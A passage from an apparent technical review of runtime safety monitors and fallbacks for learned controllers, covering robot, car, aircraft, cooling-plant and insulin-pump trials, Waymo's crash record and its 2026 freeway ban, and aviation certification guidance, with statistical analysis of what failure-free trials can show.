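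But an alarm has to come before the damage. When OpenVLA-OFT dropped an object after the horizon, the drop typically came 34 steps later. The median horizon was at step 44 and the alarm came at step 133 on average, which would probably be too late to prevent the drop.

A car crash is a serious failure that an alarm can come in time to prevent. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a simulated one-tenth-scale car. The car's controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem with a safety constraint for each obstacle. The solution includes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much that constraint raises the objective that the controller minimises. The monitor adds up these multipliers and raises an alarm when avoiding the obstacles becomes difficult, even if they are not especially close.

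In 2,000 scenarios with crossing traffic, 309 runs ended in collisions that braking could still have prevented after the run began. The monitor warned of 213 of them in time, compared with 146 for a set of 15 detectors based on quantities such as distance and time to collision. Chahine and colleagues then reran the 85 collisions that only their monitor had caught in time, with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. They have not yet compared this with braking at other moments, so braking in general may explain the result as much as the alarm does. They also reran only collisions, so the effect of braking in runs that were going well is unknown.

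Stopping on a road can cause an accident. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an emergency brake to a learned driver and ran the same 150 simulated scenes with and without it. The brake acts when an object detector finds an obstacle in the planned path and the car would need to brake hard to avoid it. On average over two rounds, the number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault fell from 34 to 11. The number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 24.

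With the brake, the car caused collisions in three scenes that had gone perfectly without it. The average number of scenes in which the car left the road also rose from 22.5 to 29, perhaps because cars that no longer crashed drove on long enough to leave the road later. Hiratsuka and colleagues had tuned the brake's thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so its benefit on new ones may be smaller.

A fallback that brakes too readily also reduces availability. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) compares two Simplex designs in the CARLA driving simulator. When an injected fault hid an obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver on its own hit it in every run, and both designs always prevented the collision. In another run, one design braked so cautiously that the car got stuck, while the other released the throttle and completed the route.

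The fallback controller in *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) can steer around obstacles as well as brake. It takes over when enough recent checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, or when the car has stalled, and it returns control after a series of consecutive clear checks. With three learned driving systems, it prevented 64 per cent of violations. The takeover decisions had an $F_3$ of 0.899, but $F_3$ puts little weight on precision, so up to about half of the takeovers could have been unnecessary.

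A correct alarm also does not help if the rest of the software does not act on it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals cross the road. A monitor based on safe-distance rules requested braking, but the software gave the driver's original plan a higher score and followed it. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. A test that counted only alarms could have recorded this run as a success for the monitor.

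## Trials on physical systems

A simulator includes only the delays, wear and sensor faults programmed into it, and hardware has others. On a small car, the steering drifts as the servo wears, the motor weakens as the battery runs down, and the onboard computer drops camera frames when it overheats. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, with a network that steers an aircraft around other traffic. Sending the network's commands directly to the vehicle's controller caused oscillations, because the vehicle responded differently from the simplified simulation used in training. They had the network plan waypoints instead, and the existing controller corrected for the difference.

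Hardware runs in real time and a crash can destroy it, so physical trials are short and contain few natural failures. Engineers therefore usually stage faults. This lets them test how a mechanism responds to a fault, but not measure how often that fault occurs in use.

### A small car with four staged faults

When conditions change, the small car's safety predictor becomes less accurate, but its confidence stays high. In their 2026 anomaly study, Mao and colleagues correct its predicted probability without changing the predictor itself. The correction uses two scores between 0 and 1. The visual score $\rho$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The dynamics score $\delta$ measures how far twelve numbers are from their values in ordinary driving. These include how jerky the steering is, how closely changes in the images follow changes in the steering, and how much the forecasts vary under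 dropout.

The correction works as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the current image and on eight copies with slightly altered contrast, colour or noise, and average the nine probabilities to get $\bar p$.
2. Compute a "temperature" $T = T_k\, e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}$, where $T_k$ is a base value for horizon $k$ and the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ are at least zero.
3. Divide the log-odds of safety by the temperature and convert the result back to a probability $\tilde p$:

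$$\ln\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

A predicted 95 per cent chance of safety becomes 81 per cent at a temperature of $T = 2$ and 68 per cent at $T = 4$. These temperatures move every forecast towards 50 per cent but never past it, so a "safe" label does not change. Only a component that uses the probability itself, such as a monitor with a 90 per cent threshold, would act differently.

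Mao and colleagues fitted the two weights on artificially altered recordings, for example with fog, pixelation or mismatched steering commands. They tested the method on 37 drives of the physical car with four other faults: darkness, blur, noise added to the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays with frozen frames. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over horizons from 5 to 50 frames. The last row is derived from the share of safe frames under each fault, which ranged from 43 to 71 per cent, and does not appear in the study.

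| Method | Darkness | Blur | Command noise | Delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Best rival method | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered images only | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaging and dynamics score | 0.225 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
| Averaging and visual score | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
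| Averaging and both scores | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |
| Always "50 per cent safe" | 0.134 | 0.207 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.110 |

The full method's average calibration error of 0.116 is 37 per cent below that of the best rival, which also adjusts the temperature according to how unfamiliar an image is. However, always forecasting a 50 per cent chance of safety would have given a slightly lower error. Roughly half of the frames were safe, so any method that moves forecasts towards 50 per cent lowers its calibration error on these data. On a road where 99 per cent of frames are safe, the same adjustment could make calibration worse whenever something harmless but unfamiliar came into view. The result for blur is better evidence for the method, because 71 per cent of those frames were safe and the method still had less than half the error of the constant forecast.

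The reported statistics also make the differences between methods look more certain than they are. Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with five divisions of the calibration data but used the same test drives each time, and only five of those drives had the processing delay.

#### Why the visual score was enough

Adding the dynamics score to the visual score did not change the average calibration error. The visual score was also better at detecting the faults that the dynamics score was meant for. Mao and colleagues had expected the visual score to miss faults in steering and timing, since each image still looks normal when such a fault begins. The visual score reached 0.813 at distinguishing frames with command noise from ordinary frames, where 0.5 is chance. The dynamics score reached 0.669, and the two together reached 0.843.

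They explain that the camera is part of the control loop, so a car that steers badly soon drifts to positions and angles that were uncommon in training, and the autoencoder reconstructs those views poorly. The weakness of this particular dynamics score probably contributed too. A sensor that compared the commanded steering angle with the actual one might have added more.

The finding would not hold for a fault that leaves the images unchanged until it is too late. For example, weak brakes have no visible effect on a straight road until the car needs to stop. The finding would also fail if the monitor used recorded images that the car's actions could not affect, or if the training images covered so many positions that images from a drifting car still resembled them. Sudden faults are also a problem because the visual score averages over the last 100 frames. One second (ten frames) after the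 images become unusual, only a tenth of the averaged frames are affected.

The study did not test whether the corrected probabilities prevent accidents, because the car did not act on them.

### Taxiing with four monitors

An aircraft project in the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, did connect monitors to a response. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes its design, a version of Simplex for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates where the centreline is, and the steering follows that estimate. Four monitors run alongside it:

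- The GPS monitor estimates the distance from the centreline by adding up the measured velocity. The system uses this estimate by preference.
- The vision monitor looks for the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when GPS and vision are both unavailable.
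- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. Its role is to help the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

The inertial monitor is only a short-term substitute because its position error grows with the square of time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30.

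The system chooses whether to continue normally, slow down or halt by predicting how far from the centreline the aircraft would come to rest. Suppose the aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the line and can brake at 2 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 2.2 metres sideways. From 5 m/s it needs 6.25 metres and drifts about half a metre. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft keep moving when it would otherwise have to stop, and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

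GPS and inertial sensors don't depend on light, so they are unlikely to fail on the same frames as the camera network. The vision monitor is more likely to fail at the same time as the network in darkness or glare.

To provoke errors, the engineers used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning data, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon data, had to taxi it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace, which led the work, describes this as a demonstration with a simulated defect, on a taxiing platform built by Boeing.

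The programme also ran tests on a small aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it. When the engineers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely resume. DARPA credits three teams jointly, so these results cannot be attributed to Cofer's four monitors alone. The demonstrations show that the monitors and the fallback can work together on a real aircraft, but neither account gives the number of runs, the false-alarm rate or the lead time, so their reliability remains unclear.

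### A collision-avoidance network in flight

The next phase covered the network that steers around other traffic. When another aircraft comes too close, this network plans a detour of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, after which the aircraft returns to its original route. Planning takes less than 60 milliseconds. In the training simulation, the other aircraft flew straight without reacting, and both aircraft's positions and speeds were known perfectly.

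Osipychev and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions. The network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98 per cent of them. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably unavoidable. The researchers still considered the failure rate too high for the network to fly without a safety layer.

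Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how that layer works:

1. An alert about nearby traffic starts both the network and a conventional backup planner, and each produces an avoidance plan.
2. The monitor predicts the path of the other aircraft and the path that its own aircraft would follow under each plan.
3. It checks whether each plan would keep the required separation.
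4. A selector passes one of the two plans to the flight computer.

A predicted loss of separation triggers the fallback, regardless of the network's confidence. This check would catch a confident but dangerous plan, provided the predicted path of the other aircraft is right. If that aircraft turns unexpectedly, both plans may become unsafe at once. The system can also request a new plan to extend the period the check covers.

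Boeing demonstrated the network in 2021 near Moses Lake, Washington, on a full-size Cessna Caravan. The test scenarios for the combined system included encounters from various angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately flawed network. The published accounts describe what the system did in such encounters but don't give the number of flights or alarms.

A few flights could easily have missed the network's faults. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, 20 encounters in a row would pass without a failure two times out of three. A later mathematical analysis found errors in a network from this project that had already flown with two aircraft. It used Marabou, a program that searches a whole range of inputs for one that violates a stated property. In some encounters at the minimum permitted distance, the network did not turn away from the approaching aircraft. In five of six standard situations,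 such as a head-on approach, Marabou found inputs for which the network did not give the expected command. Training had probably included too few cases near the minimum distance.

### Learned control of two cooling plants

In a commercial building, engineers can compare a learned controller directly with the ordinary one by measuring electricity use. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this at a university plant that cools several buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their method builds on one that Google had used in its own data centres. Commercial buildings are harder to cool efficiently than data centres because demand changes with the number of people inside, and these plants had several chillers to coordinate.

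Every five minutes, the controller chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It uses an ensemble of neural networks that Luo and colleagues retrained every day on all the data collected by then. Each network takes 50 measurements and a proposed set of settings, and predicts the energy use over a fixed period and 24 quantities that must stay within limits. For a quantity with an upper limit, the network predicts the highest value during the period.

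The controller then works in three steps:

1. It samples 100,000 combinations of settings that lie within the permitted ranges.
2. For each combination $a$ and each limit $u$, it takes the ensemble's mean prediction $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and rejects the combination unless

$$\mu_a + \alpha\sigma_a \le u,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution.

3. Among the remaining combinations, it normally chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it favours uncertain combinations instead, to collect informative data.

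Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 8 °C and $\alpha = 1$. A combination with a predicted maximum of 7.4 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C passes, because the two add up to 7.6 °C. One with a lower predicted maximum of 7.2 °C but a standard deviation of 0.9 °C fails, because the sum is 8.1 °C. The filter needs no separate model of the plant's physics, but a bad combination can pass if all the networks make the same error.

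In the trial by Luo and colleagues, the building's ordinary management system supplemented the filter. It checked every command, could change commands before they reached the equipment, and could switch safely back to its own rules. The limits on temperatures and flows allowed small violations, and the engineers made manual adjustments when the predictions were not good enough. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee that future measurements would stay within limits.

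Two field experiments compared a learned controller with the existing rules by alternating between them from day to day. Both therefore ran in similar weather, and over two weeks each ran once on every day of the week. One day's controller could still affect the next day's energy use, for example by leaving the building warmer. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other while staying within the system's limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the larger saving for the mixed-use complex and notes that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

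The whole controller produced the energy savings. The experiment compared it with the rules, not with a version without the filter, so it does not show how many violations the filter prevented or how much more energy the controller used because the filter was conservative.

### Insulin pumps that stop before glucose falls too low

Trials of insulin pumps have isolated the effect of a single mechanism, predictive suspension. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin continuously. When an algorithm predicts that glucose will fall too low, the pump stops this background delivery as a fallback. The main drawback is that glucose may rise too high after a false alarm.

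The MiniMed 640G, a commercial system, suspends insulin delivery when two conditions are met, according to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review on children and adolescents. The current glucose reading must be within 70 mg/dL of a lower limit that the patient sets, and the reading predicted for 30 minutes ahead must be within 20 mg/dL of that limit. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, a reading of 125 that is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute meets both conditions, because the forecast is 65. Unless the patient intervenes, delivery resumes after at most two hours.

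A competing system, Tandem's Basal-IQ, uses linear regression to fit a straight line to the last four readings and extends the line by 30 minutes. Forlenza and colleagues tested this system in home use in the PROLOG trial, published in 2018. The 103 participants, adults and children, used the same kind of pump and sensor for two three-week periods, one with predictive suspension and one without, in random order, so each person served as their own comparison.

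Participants spent an average of 3.1 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL with the suspension, compared with 4.5 per cent without it, a difference of about 20 minutes per day. The pump suspended delivery for an average of 104 minutes per day, but average glucose did not rise. Participants could tell which setting they were using, so changes in their behaviour might explain some of the difference.

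In this trial, a crude predictor with a well-chosen fallback was enough to help people. The result does not show that a neural network would do better, or that a learned predictor would be equally reliable after conditions change.

*Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of insulin pumps that suspend delivery at or before a low glucose reading. The studies, ten of them randomised trials, had 1,130 participants in total. Device makers funded five trials and supplied equipment or other support to three more. On the harm from false alarms, *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, an earlier review, reports only mild rises in glucose after temporary suspensions by pumps that react to a low reading.

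The measured effect of suspending insulin depends on what the pump is compared with. *Intermittent Scanning Glucose Monitoring or Predicted Low Suspend Pump Treatment* (Schierloh, Aguayo and colleagues, 2022) compared a pump that suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose with a sensor that children have to scan to get a reading. This comparison is useful to families choosing between the treatments, but the children changed both how they monitored glucose and which pump function they used, so any difference may come from either.

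### What a trial without failures shows

Suppose a system completes $n$ runs without a failure. If its failure probability per run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

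Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 15 per cent (13.9 by the exact formula). After 300 such runs it is 1 per cent. The table shows how long an aircraft that taxis ten times a day would need.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|
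| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 days |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 820 years |

The runs must also resemble later use. Three hundred taxi runs on one dry runway are little evidence of how the system performs in snow, and a software update in the middle of the trial may restart the count. Frames from the same run do not count as separate runs. The rule also applies to the whole system, so a long series of runs without failures is no evidence that the monitor works if the system would not have failed without it.

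Staging faults can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. If engineers obscure the camera 60 times and the aircraft stops safely every time, the chance that it fails to stop after such a fault is at most about 5 per cent. If records also show that the camera becomes obscured in one taxi run out of 1,000, this fault causes at most about one failure in 20,000 runs. Without staging, it would take about 60,000 runs to collect 60 such faults. But this calculation covers only the fault the engineers thought of, and it assumes that a camera covered by hand behaves like one covered by dirt or ice.

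Alternating or randomising, as in the cooling and insulin trials, shows what difference a controller or mechanism makes, but only for outcomes that occur often enough to compare. Energy use and time at low glucose accumulate every day, while severe hypoglycaemia, in which a person needs help from someone else, is much less common. The PROLOG trial recorded one severe event without the suspension and none with it. If the suspension had no effect, a single event would still fall in the period without it half the time. The three weeks with the suspension add up to about six person-years across all participants, so by the rule of three, seeing no severe events is still compatible with a rate of one per person every two years.

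Researchers can observe more events by enrolling people who are more likely to have them. *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* (Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) further analysed the SMILE trial of predictive suspension, which enrolled patients at high risk of severe hypoglycaemia. The trial's results may not carry over to people at lower risk.

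When a severe outcome is too rare to measure in a trial, researchers have to measure a milder and more frequent one instead. For example, they use time with glucose below 70 mg/dL in place of severe hypoglycaemia, and a small car's distance from the track line in place of crashes. A mechanism can improve the mild outcome without preventing the severe one. If someone takes far too much insulin for a meal, suspending background delivery may not reduce the total enough to prevent a severe episode.

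## Records of systems in service and what regulators ask for

Systems in ordinary service accumulate far more exposure than any trial. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the rule of three, an event that never occurred in that distance probably happens less than once in 90 million miles.

An operator who trusts a monitor normally switches it on everywhere, which leaves no similar vehicles without it to compare against. Operators also choose what to publish, and they have more reason to count accidents prevented than needless stops. Crashes of driverless cars in the United States are a partial exception, because companies must report them to federal safety authorities.

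The software also changes. If a fleet runs for 300 days without a failure but gets a new release every 50 days, only the last 50 days are direct evidence about the current version. Engineers can count all 300 only if they assume no release made the system worse.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by installing a new monitor in half of their vehicles first, so that the other half serves as a temporary control group. They can also run a monitor in shadow mode, where it records its alarms without acting on them. This shows how often it would have interrupted vehicles that were driving safely.

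### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google announced that a learned controller was running the cooling of several of its data centres. An earlier version, from 2016, had only recommended settings, and the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how the new controller works. Every five minutes, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then takes these precautions:

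1. The controller estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
2. It checks the best actions against a list of safety constraints that the operators have defined.
3. It sends the chosen actions from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.
4. A monitor watches for violations of the constraints. If the controller violates one, the plant automatically goes into a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes.
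5. The operators can overrule the controller or end its control at any time. Conventional rules then run the plant.

The cloud and the plant also stay in constant communication, presumably so that the plant notices when it loses contact.

The local check can stop a dangerous action even when the networks' confidence is high, because it does not depend on that confidence. It still allows actions that only waste energy. Both checks probably rely on the same temperature sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

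Gamble and Gao report that the plants needed 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling at launch than before the controller took over, and about 30 per cent less nine months later. Over those nine months, the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, and they attribute the improvement to the additional data.

That may be right, but a comparison with the past cannot rule out other causes, such as weather or new equipment. The later trial in commercial buildings alternated between controllers from day to day to address this. The graph of Google's savings is also labelled as a trailing twelve-month figure, although direct control had been running for less than a year. The early points may therefore include months before direct control began, and part of the rise may come from those months dropping out of the average.

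Gamble and Gao give no figures for rejected actions, alarms, failovers or human overrides. An average saving of 30 per cent could come from a controller that ran all the time, or from one that saved 40 per cent and ran three quarters of the time. Readers also cannot tell whether the monitor ever prevented overheating.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. A count of alarms would not include this loss of availability. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured, so a good safety record in the narrow range would be weaker evidence about the later system.

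### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a published record of interventions. It prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example when they have fainted from high acceleration or are concentrating on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

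The predictor in Auto GCAS uses a model of the aircraft's flight and a stored terrain map, and is not learned. It computes the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery manoeuvre now, rolling upright and pulling up. The system does nothing while this path clears the ground by a sufficient margin. When the margin is nearly gone, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre. The pilot does not have to act but can override the system, as Defence Blog notes. The stopping-distance check for a car in a Simplex design uses the same logic.

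A simplified calculation shows when the recovery has to start. An aircraft that dives at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 metres of height per second. If it pulls 5 g, about 4 g of that bends its path upwards, so it follows a circle of radius

$$r = \frac{v^2}{4g} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ m}$$

and loses another $r(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 137$ metres before it is level. If rolling upright takes one second, the recovery has to begin at least 237 metres above the ground. A warning that left the recovery to the pilot would have to come earlier. With a reaction time of two seconds, it would have to come at 437 metres.

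An automatic recovery can therefore wait longer than a warning, so it interrupts fewer pilots who are flying low on purpose. This matters because Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, lists among the design rules that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Pilots would probably override a system that kept interfering with their manoeuvres.

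The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. In one case in May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it.

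These saves are evidence about the mechanism, and they partly make up for the lack of a control group. An aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot will hit the ground within seconds unless something intervenes, and engineers can compute where. It is less certain that an aircraft would have crashed if its pilot was conscious and might have pulled up a moment later.

The number of saves gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate, because it does not include unnecessary pull-ups or crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths, but a dozen saves could not establish that figure. Even with no failures, 12 saves would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as low as 78 per cent. The estimate presumably rests on flight tests or an analysis of past accidents.

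The system has also changed in service. In 2016, the Air Force was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, and in 2019 the technology moved to another aircraft, the F-35.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, have each published an analysis comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) report the results of the IIHS analysis, which was published in July 2026.

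| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | Over 270 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Areas | Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco | Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco |
| What counts | Crashes with an injury, regardless of fault | Crashes serious enough to report to the police |
| Difference from human drivers | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

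Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. The IIHS study, which is independent of the company, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies count different events, but both find a large difference.

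The results vary by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports IIHS findings that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Benzinga reports that it was higher than that of human drivers in Austin. The combined figure therefore depends on where the cars drive most. The IIHS data end in 2024, so they describe older software.

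The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence. Human driving in the United States results in slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in 271 million miles of average driving.

### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

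The California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem persisted. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five areas in total. The ban also covers driverless testing on California freeways, but Waymo will continue testing with trained specialists, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026). The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its corrections work.

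The suspension is consistent with the crash statistics, because a car that drives into a construction closure is included in a count of injury crashes only if it crashes and someone is hurt. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison, with data through December 2025, also used human crash rates for surface streets, which are a poor guide to safety on freeways.

Neither the crash record nor the suspension isolates the effect of the monitors and fallbacks. The crash rate depends on the whole system, including sensors, predictors, driving software, maps and the choice of roads. Without the monitors, the software might have had 200 injury crashes or 1,000, and the recorded total of roughly 185 is compatible with either.

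The construction closure is ambiguous in the same way. The cars may not have recognised the closure, they may have recognised it and followed a bad plan anyway, or a monitor may have raised an alarm when there was no safe place to stop. Each failure calls for a different correction. To tell them apart, engineers need the monitor's record from the seconds before each incident. They also need its record from uneventful miles, because a monitor that raised an alarm at every row of cones would have raised one here too.

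Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation. It uses a separate safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Certification rules for learned components are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposals, and the standards bodies ASTM International and ISO have published voluntary documents. Two EU laws are also relevant, a regulation on automated driving and the general AI Act.

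| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft, comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| ASTM F3269 | 2017, revised 2021 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary specification |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 2022 | Law |
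| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Law, with duties phased in |

The dates for EASA's documents come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

Issue 02, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. It asks applicants to build a system that can

- state how confident it is in each output of the learned component,
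- check that inputs lie within the operational design domain,
- check that outputs stay within specified performance limits,
- check that confidence stays at a specified level, and
- record the results of these checks.

EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe when inputs fall outside the conditions the system is meant for. It acknowledges that detecting such inputs is much harder when they are camera images than when they are a few numbers.

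EASA treats the fallback as an additional layer for applicants who cannot fully explain a network or show that its training was adequate. They can monitor the network's output, disable the network when necessary and recover through a traditional backup system. Applicants are more likely to need this layer for more critical functions, but it cannot replace a safety assessment.

Under the guidance, applicants whose designs rely on independent components should also check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. A low miss rate from testing the monitor separately would not satisfy this.

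EASA currently excludes learned components from the two highest levels of criticality, A and B, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also prohibits lowering the required level for items within a learned component. Under the Simplex-like arrangement in ASTM F3269, engineers can concentrate the strictest assurance on the monitor and the recovery function. EASA's rule against lowering levels seems to limit this approach, at least when the monitor is part of the learned component. EASA plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

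#### A fallback that covers every listed case

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network could meet a very strict requirement when its inputs are simple. The example is a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A large table lists the right advice for each combination of quantities such as distance, angle and time to closest approach, but tables for full-scale systems need more memory than current aircraft computers have.

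They train a small network to reproduce the table, run it on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a short list. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the case is not there. The networks in the best designs reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries, and the list corrected the rest. The horizontal version of the system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude.

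The combination agrees with the table at every listed point, so at those points the monitor misses no errors and raises no false alarms. The table's advice could still be wrong, and a real encounter usually falls between the listed points.

The method also requires engineers to list all cases. If they divide each quantity into ten ranges, six quantities give a million combinations and twelve give a trillion. An exhaustive list is infeasible for camera images. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty with EASA's request for evidence that the design domain has no safety gaps.

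#### Records after approval

EASA's Issue 02 also says that the system should record enough data in service to reveal departures from expected behaviour, reconstruct the inputs and outputs that led to them, and follow trends over time. The applicant should use these data to keep reassessing safety. Such records could supply the alarm and failover counts missing from Gamble and Gao's account of Google's cooling system. However, EASA asks that the data be available to the people entitled to use them, and does not ask for publication.

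Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June, extends this framework to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposed specifications cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. A traffic-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning, like the one Boeing flew in 2021, would therefore have to wait for that addition.

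### Road vehicles and the AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It complements two older standards: ISO 26262, on malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a pedestrian detector missing someone in glare. The specification covers a component's whole life, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring in use, and leaves the choice of monitor and fallback to the manufacturer.

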